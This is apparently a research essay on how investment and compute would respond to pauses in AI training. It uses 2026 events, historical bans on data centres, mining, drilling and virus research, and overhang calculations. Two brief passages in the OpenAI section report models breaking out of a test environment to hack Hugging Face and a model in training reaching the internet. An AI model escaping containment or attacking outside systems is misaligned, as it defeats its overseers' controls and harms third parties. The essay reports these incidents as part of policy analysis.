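McCluskey's published results give figures for revenue and share prices but not for chip orders, data-centre construction or loan defaults. The 90% cut in training spending is an assumption, and a developer with take-or-pay contracts couldn't reduce its payments nearly as fast as its training. His revenue figures for 2026 and 2027 are the same with and without the pause, so they don't reflect anyone preparing for it. McCluskey himself was preparing by selling 1% to 2% of his AI shares a week, because he thought a debate about a pause could lower their price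 within a year.

### Funding and orders during real pauses

In the months after the 2023 open letter, investment in AI grew quickly. In May 2023 Nvidia forecast quarterly revenue of about $11 billion, over 50% more than analysts had expected, and its shares rose 24% in a day. The start-up Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in June. Anthropic secured investments of up to $4 billion from Amazon in September and up to $2 billion from Google in October. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company in July. But no laboratory had paused as the letter asked, so these investments don't show how investors would act during a pause.

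On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier (Chow, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*, 2026). Anthropic disabled both models for everyone but kept its older ones running (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*, 2026). The company objected that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) described the order as the government's most significant restriction on advanced models up to that point.

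Anthropic's shares did not yet trade publicly, so there was no daily share price to track investors' reaction. Its last private round, in May, raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI reportedly in talks for USD 30 bln raise ahead of IPO* (2026). Sales give a better indication. Anthropic's revenue kept growing quickly in the third quarter, so the order did it little lasting commercial damage. But the order affected only two models and did not restrict training.

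OpenAI paused some of its training that summer, after its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The company disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 August, that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from scores. OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that smaller runs and work on customer products continued, and describes this as the company's first pause in development for safety reasons.

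One day before that statement, OpenAI announced a 20-year lease on a data centre in Ohio. The site will start with 4.25 gigawatts of capacity and could grow to 8, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI To Lease Massive New AI Data Centre In US* (2026). If OpenAI left and the owner could neither find a suitable tenant nor sell the site for its full value, Nvidia would cover the difference, up to $105 billion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Locks In Lease for Huge Data Center in Ohio* reports that Nvidia had first planned to guarantee about $250 billion. Nvidia's shares fell 5% in late July when that plan became public, and the companies changed the guarantee to address investors' concerns. Investors limited this deal, but they were worried about Nvidia's exposure to its own customers.

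On 8 September, OpenAI signed another multi-year computing contract, this one for capacity at two data centres in Malaysia, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia-backed Firmus signs deal with OpenAI for Malaysia data centre capacity*. The pause may even have increased the company's need for compute. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it monitors.

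A second pause began after 20 September, when a model in training exploited a faulty setting and reached the internet, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI restarted frontier training on 1 October. OpenAI was raising money at the same time. Investors had approached it with offers in September, according to CNBC reporting summarised in 金融界's *OpenAI拟融资至多300亿美元，投前估值1.25万亿美元* (2026). By the end of September it was seeking $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to The Paypers.

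OpenAI raised less than it wanted. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that by 6 November the company had received $11 billion of a round that could reach $20 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. That valuation was still about 47% higher than in March. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* puts the amount at $15 billion and reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter on revenue of about $10 billion. A company losing that much depends on new money whether or not there is a pause.

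Reports don't attribute the smaller round to the pause. Інше ТВ's *ШІ-гіганта OpenAI оцінили у $1,25 трлн* (2026), citing Bloomberg, points to a fall in AI shares, fears of overspending on infrastructure, and possible new obstacles to data-centre construction after the US midterm elections. The last of these is the closest thing in this episode to a compulsory restriction, though it would affect construction rather than AI development itself. Nobody has separated its effect on the round from the effects of the other two.

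OpenAI also delayed its stock market listing. In September, Altman ruled out a 2026 listing, citing safety. But 金融界 reports that the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had already told staff in August that OpenAI would go public in 2027, so the safety debate explains at most part of the delay.

### Share prices after Amodei's September essay

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on Saturday 12 September. He argued that AI had advanced much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He wrote that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law made this difficult. Anthropic's only immediate step was to promise outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. Altman and Musk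 publicly agreed with Amodei.

Chip shares fell sharply on Monday. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index closed down 5.9%, while the S&P 500 lost 0.5% and an index of software companies gained 3.3%, according to finanzen.at's *U.S. Stocks Pare Early Losses But Still Close Mostly Lower* (2026). SoftBank, which owns part of OpenAI, fell 11%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). Hindustan Times' *AI stocks at risk?* reports that the investor Jason Calacanis had warned that AI shares could lose more than 10% that day.

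Shares in some of the largest chip buyers rose. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in morning trading Alphabet rose almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta 1.4%, though Amazon fell 1.6%. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that the gains might make sense because, if AI improved more slowly, the cloud companies could stop building data centres and keep earning money from those they already had. If that is right, Alphabet's share price rose because investors thought it might spend less, so a higher share price can accompany lower investment.

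These moves look very different from McCluskey's results. If Monday's prices had changed only because investors thought his pause had become more likely, the fall in chip shares would imply that its probability had risen by about 10 percentage points, and the fall in the S&P 500 would imply a rise of about 2 points. The gains at Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta would imply that the probability had fallen. Investors were either imagining a different kind of slowdown or responding to other news as well.

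There was plenty of other news. The interest rate on ten-year US government debt briefly passed 5% for the first time since 2023, and traders saw a 90% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise its rate that week, according to The Business Times' *US stocks*. Oil had risen above $105 a barrel after attacks on Saudi energy facilities. Higher interest rates hurt chip makers because they reduce the present value of distant profits and make borrowing for data centres more expensive.

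Interest rates can't easily explain why software shares rose on the same day. Those shares had recently fallen because investors feared competition from AI companies, so a slowdown in AI would help software shares. The essay probably explains some of the gap between chip and software shares, but the fall in chip shares was not exceptional. In early July the same index had lost 12% in two sessions as investors moved from chips into software, according to *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days* (Constantin, 2026).

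The fall was also brief. Mint's *Chip stocks surge* reports that by 17 September Intel had reached its highest price in more than two months and Nvidia was rising for a third day. By then the Federal Reserve had raised its rate as expected and the interest rate on government debt had fallen slightly, so the recovery has more than one possible cause too.

Orders didn't visibly change. KC Rajkumar, an analyst at Lynx Equity Strategies, checked the supply chain that week and found no slowdown in AI chip deliveries and no cancelled memory orders, according to finanzen.net's *Aktien von AMD, Marvell, NVIDIA & Co. erholen sich weiter* (2026). This is weak evidence, since customers had ordered those chips long before the essay and had only a few days to reconsider. Funding also seemed to continue. On the day of the sell-off, Nvidia was reportedly discussing an investment of up to $10 billion in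 Anthropic, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Shares Slide 3.15%*. The financing for Anthropic's Broadcom equipment went ahead in October.

Analysts had several reasons for expecting spending to continue, some of which would still apply in a compulsory pause. Joel Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis told the Los Angeles Times that growth would slow only slightly, because existing models could keep serving customers. The asset manager Invesco expected developers to keep making smaller, cheaper copies of the best models, which would bring in more customers and so increase demand for computing.

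Their other reasons assume that no real pause would happen. Luria pointed out that no laboratory had announced a moratorium on training. Invesco doubted that the laboratories were serious and noted that Anthropic had not visibly changed its infrastructure plans. Dan Ives, a technology analyst, told investors that Meta and other developers would use any slowdown at OpenAI and Anthropic to catch up, and that Chinese companies weren't slowing down at all. This competition would keep chip orders high during a partial pause, but not if every large buyer had to stop.

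Others were more worried. Timothy Arcuri of the bank UBS called the debate a considerable new risk for chip makers, though he didn't expect a massive slowdown, according to finanzen.at's *ROUNDUP/Aktien New York Schluss* (2026). Ipek Ozkardeskaya of Swissquote, another bank, was concerned about debt. She said in The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry's biggest names sound the alarm* that leases, loans and power commitments would remain even if revenue grew more slowly. Lenders who share that concern might charge more to finance the next data centre, or decline to finance it.

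### Anthropic's share sale and delayed training run

Investors put new money into Anthropic two months after Amodei's essay. On 19 November the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion in total, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That alone would cover the computing payments due in the year to September 2027. The offering price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, and the shares rose 17% on the first day, bringing its value to roughly $1.75 trillion.

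Some investors had once expected OpenAI to be valued at around $2 trillion, according to bdnews24's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). The essay may have contributed to the lower valuation, but AI shares in general had fallen in the meantime. In early November, chip companies were suffering a "crisis of confidence", according to a Bernstein analyst quoted in MarketWatch's *Chip stocks are suffering from a 'crisis of confidence'* (2026). Large technology companies were still spending heavily at the time.

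The sale shows that investors will fund a developer whose chief executive calls for slower progress. But Anthropic was still releasing models and its sales were growing quickly, so the sale doesn't show whether investors would fund a developer that had stopped.

Amodei announced the six-week pretraining delay on 30 November, eleven days after the listing, so buyers in the offering had already agreed on a price and paid. Lotz reports that Anthropic wanted time to secure its model weights and improve its alignment work, and that it would wait longer if necessary. The measures Lotz describes don't include cutting orders for chips or data centres.

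The share price fell below $83 within a week of the listing, as Terrats (2026) reports in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, but on 4 December it was about 45% above that level, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). The delay clearly didn't cause a collapse, but the higher price doesn't show that investors welcomed it. The offering covered only about 5% of the company, so a fairly small group of buyers could move the price. Funds that track a share index must also buy a large new company when the index adds it, whatever they think of its plans, and other investors often buy in advance to sell to them.

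### Why a long compulsory pause would be different

A data centre that opens six weeks early loses very little, because six weeks is about 2% of a five-year chip lease and the tenant can use the chips for something else in the meantime. OpenAI's September pause lasted only 11 days. A two-year pause would take up 40% of the same lease. Developers book capacity long before they use it, so a company in a six-week pause still needs to order chips for the runs that will follow, but in a two-year pause it could skip a whole round of orders.

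A company that pauses voluntarily also chooses when the pause starts and ends. It can pick a time when it can withstand the effects, and investors know that it can restart if a rival gets too far ahead. Amodei wrote that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Under a compulsory pause, a company could not restart early, but it would also have less reason to fear that a rival would overtake it.

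Partial pauses leave most of the demand for chips in place. In August, OpenAI stopped one stage of training on some models, but it continued its smaller runs and its competitors kept training. If OpenAI had given up any computing capacity, another developer would probably have taken it. If a pause covered every large developer, none of them would take that capacity for training, and suppliers would have to rely on customers' demand for existing models.

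Investors would also know much less about the future than they did during OpenAI's pauses, when they learned the outcome within weeks. In a long compulsory pause, they would have to guess when training could resume and how much regulators would then allow. Bernanke's argument suggests that many would postpone new data centres until they knew. A government could reduce the uncertainty by publishing a restart date in advance, which would give companies a reason to keep building so that they had as much computing power as possible when the pause ended.

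## Where has money gone when governments banned building or research?

No government has imposed a long, compulsory pause on AI training, but governments have stopped other kinds of building and research. Investors affected by such a ban can stop investing, wait for the ban to end, or move their money to places and uses it doesn't cover. This last response, known as displacement, would weaken an AI pause most, because development would continue elsewhere.

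### Singapore's data centres and the growth of Johor

In the five years to early 2021, Singapore approved 14 data centres on state-owned industrial land, with room for 768 megawatts of computing equipment, up from 307 megawatts in the previous five years. The government was concerned about electricity and water use, and in 2019 it told the industry that it would temporarily release no more state land for data centres and allow no new ones on state land already in use, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's answer to a parliamentary question, *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021). Developers could still build facilities that already had permission, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Singapore selects Equinix, Microsoft, AirTrunk and GDS for 80MW data center trial*.

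The pause lasted about three years. In July 2022, Singapore invited companies to compete for permission to build data centres, according to *Launch of pilot Data Centre Call for Application* (2022), a notice from IMDA, the media and communications regulator. A year later, EDB (2023), the economic development agency, announced awards of about 80 megawatts to four operators, roughly what Singapore had previously approved every six months. Total capacity still grew, from about 1,000 megawatts in 2021 (Ministry of Trade and Industry, *Written reply to PQ on data centres*, 2022) to more than 1,400 in February 2026 (MDDI, the digital ministry, 2026).

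Many developers went to Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore. Johor had only 10 megawatts of data-centre capacity at the start of 2021, according to W.Media's *Johor*. By February 2024, the research firm DC Byte (2024) counted more than 1,500 megawatts, including sites under construction or in early planning. Malaysia approved about $26.6 billion of data-centre investment between 2021 and 2023, at least a quarter of it in Johor, according to South China Morning Post's *Singapore spillover data centres benefits Malaysia's Johor*.

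Data centers in Johor, Malaysia, continued to attract investment after Singapore began allowing new ones again. *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that seven banks provided another $3.67 billion for DayOne's sites in Johor. DayOne remained based in Singapore while spending on construction in Malaysia.

The pause probably caused only part of Johor's growth. Had Singapore kept approving data centres at its average rate for the five years to early 2021, it would have approved about 770 megawatts between early 2019 and early 2024, half of Johor's total. The figure could be much higher, because approvals had more than doubled from one five-year period to the next and the average includes part of the pause. But Johor also had plenty of land and cheaper power (Rajah & Tann Asia, *Rise of Johor as Data Centre Hub*, 2024), and demand for AI computing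 grew almost everywhere after 2022. Johor also still had almost no data centres well over a year into the pause.

Johor now rejects the least efficient data centre designs and limits how much power and water the others may use, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia data centre boom enters ‘reset mode’ as resource, funding realities bite*. Large companies are still investing there despite local protests, as Khaleej Times' *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026) reports.

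### China's ban on cryptocurrency mining

Bitcoin miners run specialised machines that compete to process transactions and earn new coins. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China had about 75% of the network's computing power in September 2019 and 46% in April 2021. On 21 May 2021, a committee of China's State Council promised a crackdown. Within weeks, several of the main mining provinces ordered miners to shut down. In September, the central government banned new mining projects nationwide and told local officials to phase out existing ones.

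The network's total computing power fell by about half between mid-May and early July, then returned to its old level by December. The Cambridge estimates show the American share rising from 17% in April to 35% in August. Most of that rise came from the shrinking total rather than from computing power moving to the United States. If 46% of a network disappears and nothing else changes, a country that had 17% of the old total has about 31% of the new one.

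The recovery in total computing power is better evidence of displacement. China's estimated share was about 21% in January 2022, so miners in other countries must have been running roughly one and a half times as much computing power as before the ban. Some had bought new machines, and others were using machines shipped from China. China's estimated share fell to zero in July and August 2021 and jumped to 22% in September, probably because many miners there had hidden their location and never stopped.

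Bitcoin's design gave miners an unusually strong reason to move quickly. The network issues a nearly fixed number of coins a day, however many machines are running. When half the machines went offline, each remaining one earned about twice as many coins. Kazakhstan attracted many miners with cheap electricity, but it ran short of power and cut off their electricity in January 2022, so some had to move again.

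### The Gulf of Mexico drilling moratorium

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused a huge oil spill. At the end of May the US government suspended deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico for six months. The ban stopped work on 33 exploratory wells but let companies keep pumping oil from existing ones. A judge blocked it in June. The Interior Department issued a new ban in July, due to expire on 30 November, and lifted it on 12 October.

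The drilling halt therefore had little immediate effect on production. Federal waters in the Gulf produced about 1.55 million barrels a day in 2010, nearly the same as in 2009, according to the US Energy Information Administration. Output fell to about 1.3 million in 2011 and didn't pass its 2010 level until 2016. Old wells produce less over time, and companies had drilled fewer new ones to replace them. An AI developer under a training ban could likewise keep selling access to its existing models for some time before customers noticed the lack of new ones.

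Deepwater rigs can move between oceans, but most stayed in the Gulf of Mexico during the US drilling ban in the summer of 2010. Diamond Offshore, a rig owner, sent one to Egypt and another to the Republic of Congo. A US government report from that September, *Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium on the Gulf Coast Economy*, estimated that the ban had temporarily reduced employment by 8,000 to 12,000 jobs, but found that rig operators had kept most of their workers. The operators expected to resume drilling for the same oil after the ban.

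Some companies changed their contracts to make waiting affordable. Shell and the rig owner Noble agreed that Shell would pay a lower daily rate while the restrictions lasted, and they would extend the contract by the time lost. The oil company Anadarko argued that the ban released it from its contract, and Noble sued. During a training ban, AI developers and their suppliers could also have to choose between renegotiating their take-or-pay contracts and fighting over them in court.

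Regulators had written stricter safety rules, and after the moratorium ended, they didn't approve the first new well of the kind they had halted until 28 February 2011. In practice, the official six-month ban became a halt of about nine months. By 2013, however, more deepwater rigs were working in the Gulf than before the accident.

### The pause in funding for virus research

In October 2014 the US government stopped new federal funding for experiments it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. It also asked scientists who already had grants to stop voluntarily. The pause initially affected 21 projects. The National Institutes of Health, the main funder, later exempted ten of them, including some aimed at developing animals for testing MERS treatments. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a review process for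 such work.

Some of the leading scientists waited out the pause. By early 2019 officials had approved influenza projects led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands, whose experiments had helped start the controversy in 2011. Fouchier's laboratory had relied on American grants, so the pause affected work outside the United States without any action by the Dutch government. Unlike a ban on building, a ban on funding can therefore affect work in other countries.

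The definition of the forbidden work left room for disagreement. In 2016 the National Institutes of Health decided that the pause didn't cover an American-funded project on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which included experiments that combined parts of different viruses. Critics have disputed that decision. The pause also didn't cover private or foreign funding, and there is no good public count of similar experiments funded by those sources. This case is therefore better evidence of whether scientists waited than of whether money moved.

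### American restrictions on data centres in 2026

In July, New York froze permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more until officials finish an environmental study. Governor Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but the freeze has no fixed deadline, according to Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). Projects that need only local permits can go ahead, as can sites used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or certain research.

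New York's statewide moratorium on data centres halted projects worth $10 billion, according to Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). The affected projects are likely to include a 500-megawatt site in Genesee County, WXXI News' *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026) reports. But New York had only six data centres in planning in February, according to Reason's *New York Becomes the First State To Ban New Data Centers* (2026).

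Local bans are much more common but have delayed very little. SemiAnalysis checked more than 300 of them against individual construction projects and found that, together with New York's order, they had probably delayed three projects totaling 2.3 gigawatts of capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. SemiAnalysis expects 38 gigawatts to open in the United States in 2027 alone.

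A local ban usually freezes new applications, so it doesn't affect a project that already has its permits. It may also expire before a later project needs a permit. Michigan has 45 local bans, but they would delay almost no planned capacity. Brownsville, Texas, removed the site of a planned SpaceX data centre from its city limits, so the city's moratorium doesn't cover it.

Texas has a much larger market, so its restrictions could matter more. Governor Greg Abbott stopped new grid approvals in August and environmental permits in September. The permits resumed on 17 November, but his successor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a new moratorium from 19 January 2027. If it lasts until September, it will delay about 3 gigawatts of data center capacity, according to Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026). If pauses continued for another year, they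 would delay more than 10 gigawatts, and the country would have about 170 gigawatts at the end of 2029 instead of 177. Rystad expects most of the delayed capacity to open by the end of 2030.

The promised moratorium also gives developers a reason to hurry. Some could clear their land before January by applying early for storm-water permits. Lueck and Michael found the same kind of response among forest owners who expected restrictions.

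Other estimates sound far more serious because they count planned data centres. *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* (Thomas, 2026) adds up all planned capacity in the nine states whose governors or governors-elect have promised or imposed a pause. Goldman Sachs estimates that moratoriums could delay as much as 45% of planned US data centres, according to *Data center diaspora* (Sunnucks). But developers will never build many of these projects. Rystad expects only 121 of the 300 gigawatts announced for 2027 to 2030 to open in that period.

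The regulatory research company RegLayer counted at least 47 large projects delayed, withdrawn or blocked in 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays*. RegLayer calls this a conservative figure because it concentrated on the largest projects. The published total doesn't separate bans from other causes, so it is unclear from it how many projects would have gone ahead without bans.

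### Power shortages, dearer credit and bans

Data centres were running late before New York or Texas acted. In February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate warned that up to half of the projects due worldwide that year could face delays, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). The firm blamed local opposition and shortages of power and grid equipment. As much as 11 gigawatts of the capacity due in 2026 showed no sign of construction. SemiAnalysis objects in *Stop saying half of 2026 US datacenter* that many such projects were speculative announcements with unrealistic dates, so the lack of construction doesn't mean the industry is building more slowly than serious investors had planned.

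Rystad expects about 72 gigawatts to be added in the United States in 2027 and 2028, and slow construction pushes nearly a third of that, more than 20 gigawatts, past its planned year. As a rough comparison, a Texas moratorium that ends in September delays about 3 gigawatts.

Borrowing has also become harder. In February investors sought to buy nearly five times as many bonds as the largest technology companies were selling, but by July less than twice as many, according to the Swedish business site Realtid. Hindustan Times reports that shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell by almost a quarter in one week. Nebius, a competitor, said in September that it had raised about a fifth of the $250 billion it needed for its planned data centres.

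Bans can make these problems worse. A permit delay can trigger late-delivery clauses like those in Anthropic's contracts with Lambda and Nscale, which increases the risk to lenders. Rystad thinks rules like Virginia's will discourage speculative projects more than temporary moratoriums do. From January, the state will require new data centres to commit to paying for grid capacity for 14 years and provide up to $1.5 million per megawatt as security, or up to $150 million for a 100-megawatt site.

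None of this has stopped investment overall. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta still plan to spend $745 billion on data centres, chips and other computing, according to Fakti.bg. UA.News' *US governors-elect promise to limit data centers* reports that the eight largest North American markets had nearly 25% more capacity under construction in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. This was before the New York and Texas restrictions, so the increase doesn't show how builders responded to them.

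There is little direct evidence that the restrictions have moved projects elsewhere. The trade group Tech:NYC warned that New York's order would send investment out of the state, but it was lobbying against the order. Sunnucks reports that Google announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia the day after the November elections. Google must have started planning an expansion of that size well before the vote, although it may already have expected tighter American rules.

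Displacement is also hard to see because developers keep several possible sites for each data centre. *Election Aftershocks* (Nieboer, 2026) estimates that they already hold land for 272 gigawatts and expects them to look for more land as permits become less certain. A developer that abandons a site in Ohio and builds in Indiana may be responding to a ban, or may have preferred Indiana all along. More restrictions could increase the number of announced projects, since developers would need more backup sites.

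### What AI has in common with these cases

The table compares the five cases on the features that seem most likely to affect whether money waits or moves.

| Case | Could the assets move? | Did other places join? | Did investors expect the ban to end? | What mostly happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, data centres | Only projects not yet built | No, Johor welcomed them | Yes, but without a date | New projects moved |
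| China, Bitcoin mining | Yes, within weeks or months | No | No | Machines moved, and some miners hid |
| Gulf of Mexico, drilling | Rigs could, oil could not | Very few | Yes, after six months | Companies waited |
| United States, virus research | Scientists could, slowly | No, but US grants also funded work abroad | Yes, but without a date | Some work continued under exemptions, some scientists waited |
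| United States, data centres | Only projects not yet built | Some states and many localities | Usually | Most construction continued |

Companies that could move didn't always leave. Rig owners mostly stayed in the Gulf because they expected to drill again soon, while Chinese miners, who had no such expectation, left. Five cases are too few to separate these influences properly, and in none of them did most of the places companies could have moved to join the ban. They are therefore weak evidence of how a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose would affect investment.

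AI chips resemble Bitcoin mining machines because they are valuable, portable and expensive to leave idle. Nieboer estimates that a one-year wait for power after the hardware is delivered costs the owner between $8.4 million and $14.7 million per megawatt, or roughly $0.8 billion to $1.5 billion at a 100-megawatt site. However, large AI training runs are harder to move than Bitcoin mining because they need thousands of closely connected chips, often with liquid cooling, while a miner can run separate machines in a warehouse. US export rules also limit where a company can send advanced AI chips.

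A ban on AI training would give chip owners less reason to move their hardware than China's mining ban gave Bitcoin miners. Mining machines are useless for almost anything but mining, whereas AI chips could stay in the same building and run existing models for customers. If the law also banned inference, or if customers didn't need all the chips, owners would have a much stronger reason to send the chips abroad.

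AI data centres are more like Singapore's data centres than the Gulf's oil, which companies could extract only from the Gulf itself. Existing buildings stay where they are, but a developer can put the next one in another country. Johor's experience suggests that this takes years when the destination starts with little capacity. A laboratory could train models elsewhere much sooner by renting an existing data centre. Its staff could run the work over the internet and copy the model's weights to another country without shipping any chips.

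AI researchers, like virologists, can take their skills to another country. But they need far more computing power than they could buy themselves, so where they go depends on who will supply it. Private companies pay for most frontier AI work, so a halt in government grants would affect that work much less than such a halt affected virus research. During a training ban, many researchers could keep their jobs by working on products or safety.

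Whether a ban succeeds also depends on its purpose. Singapore wanted to limit its own use of electricity and water, so a data centre that moved to Johor still served that aim. New York would likewise save electricity if a project went to Ohio. But a dangerous virus or AI model can cause harm across borders, so moving a training run from California to Malaysia would leave the main danger in place.

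## If compute keeps growing, how much time does a pause buy?

Suppose every laboratory stops its large training runs for a year and nobody moves the work abroad. Chips ordered before the pause still arrive, and by the end of the year Anthropic might have about twice as many as at the start. Researchers call this build-up a compute overhang, and it allows a rapid advance once the pause ends.

*Cruxes for overhang*, from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, describes two extremes. In one, laboratories quickly catch up with the trend they would have followed without a pause, so advances due well after the pause ends aren't delayed. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate from the point where it stopped, so a 12-month pause delays every later advance by 12 months. AI Impacts expects the outcome to fall somewhere between the two but doesn't know where.

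### A worked example

The following illustration, which is not a forecast, falls between those extremes. Suppose that progress depends on cumulative compute, the total that developers have ever used to improve their models, and that the compute available to them grows by a factor of 2.2 each year. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI's compute grew at about that rate as its yearly compute spending rose from around $6 billion in mid-2024 to roughly $13 billion in mid-2025.

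Count today's compute as 1. After t years, developers have 2.2^t. A milestone that is two years away without a pause therefore needs this much compute in total:

(2.2² − 1) ÷ ln 2.2 = 3.84 ÷ 0.788 = 4.87

In other words, today's chips would take 4.87 years to do the work, but growth reduces that to two.

Now suppose a 12-month pause begins today and chip purchases continue. Nothing that developers do in the first year counts, but they restart with 2.2 times as much compute. They reach the milestone after T years, where:

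(2.2^T − 2.2) ÷ 0.788 = 4.87

This gives 2.2^T = 6.04, so T is 2.28 years. The 12-month pause has delayed the milestone by 0.28 years, or about 3.4 months.

If compute also stops growing during the pause, developers restart with the same compute they had before. They still need two years to reach the milestone, so it arrives 12 months late. If compute grows 1.5 times during the pause instead of 2.2 times, the delay is about 7.3 months.

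For yearly growth G, a pause of P years and a milestone T years away, the delay in years when purchases continue is:

ln(1 + (G^P − 1) ÷ G^T) ÷ ln G

The table shows what a 12-month pause achieves at other growth rates and for other milestones.

| Yearly growth in compute | Milestone 1 year away | Milestone 2 years away | Milestone 4 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
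| 1.5 times | 8.5 months | 5.9 months | 2.8 months |
| 2.2 times | 6.6 months | 3.4 months | 0.8 months |
| 3 times | 5.6 months | 2.2 months | 0.3 months |
| 4 times | 4.8 months | 1.5 months | 0.1 months |

Epoch's growth figure is based on spending. Chips also improve each year, so the computing power developers receive probably grows closer to threefold a year.

A pause buys more time when it begins shortly before a milestone, because developers then have less time to use the extra chips. For distant milestones, the compute lost in the paused year is small compared with the compute added later.

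Progress is also faster after the restart. Developers cover the last stretch before the two-year milestone in about 8.7 months, compared with 12 months without a pause. They reach the milestone later, but they have less time to study the models that come just before it.

Much of the concern about overhang is about this final stretch. *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) opposed a pause partly because it could make sudden jumps in capability more likely, and attributed almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI to such jumps. AI Impacts also considers time near the end more valuable, since researchers then have more powerful models to work with and a clearer idea of what dangerous ones look like. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026) concludes that a pause that ends before this critical period may not lengthen it and could even shorten it. It recommends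 brakes that a government can adjust, such as a limit on compute that rises at a controlled rate.

The worked example leaves out several things that would change the delay:

- Developers could move chips from customers to training when the pause ends, which would make the overhang larger.
- Laboratories learn from each training run. AI Impacts expects a very large run to go better if the developer did one a tenth of the size a year earlier, so a laboratory that had skipped a step would probably waste some of its extra compute.
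- New models bring in money and help with research. A laboratory that had to do without them for a year would lose some of both.
- Research need not stop during a pause on large training runs.

### Why it matters whether research continues

If developers spend the paused year on small experiments, and each unit of compute they use contributes half as much progress as usual, the delay to the two-year milestone falls from 3.4 months to 1.8. If compute also stops growing, the delay falls only from 12 months to 10.7, because developers have far fewer chips to experiment with and no overhang when the pause ends.

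Even this may underestimate what research can do, because better algorithms make every chip more useful as soon as training resumes. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability has been falling to about a third of its previous level each year.

At that rate, a run postponed by six weeks would need about 12% less compute. With compute growing by a factor of 2.2 a year, the developer would also have about 10% more compute available. A four-month run could then finish in about 3.2 months, which recovers more than half of the six-week delay.

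Estimates for Anthropic's actual six-week delay are even lower. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports results from the AI Futures Project's model of AI development. The median estimate is that delaying pretraining by six weeks, while other research continues, postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

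A waiting period, such as Anthropic's experimental 14 days, does more because researchers have to work with an older model until it ends. Lifland gives median delays for two milestones: AI that fully automates AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Waiting period | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
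| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

The 14-day rule would therefore gain several times as much time as the six-week delay, but only if the laboratory followed it throughout the period when AI was taking over AI research. The figures for 60 to 90 days are based on the generous assumption that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. All the estimates come from wide ranges of possible outcomes.

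The second milestone moves further than the first, probably because AI would be improving faster by then. Researchers lose little by having to use a two-week-old model when progress is slow, but they lose much more when AI systems do most of the research and improve every day.

### Can a limit on compute slow algorithmic progress?

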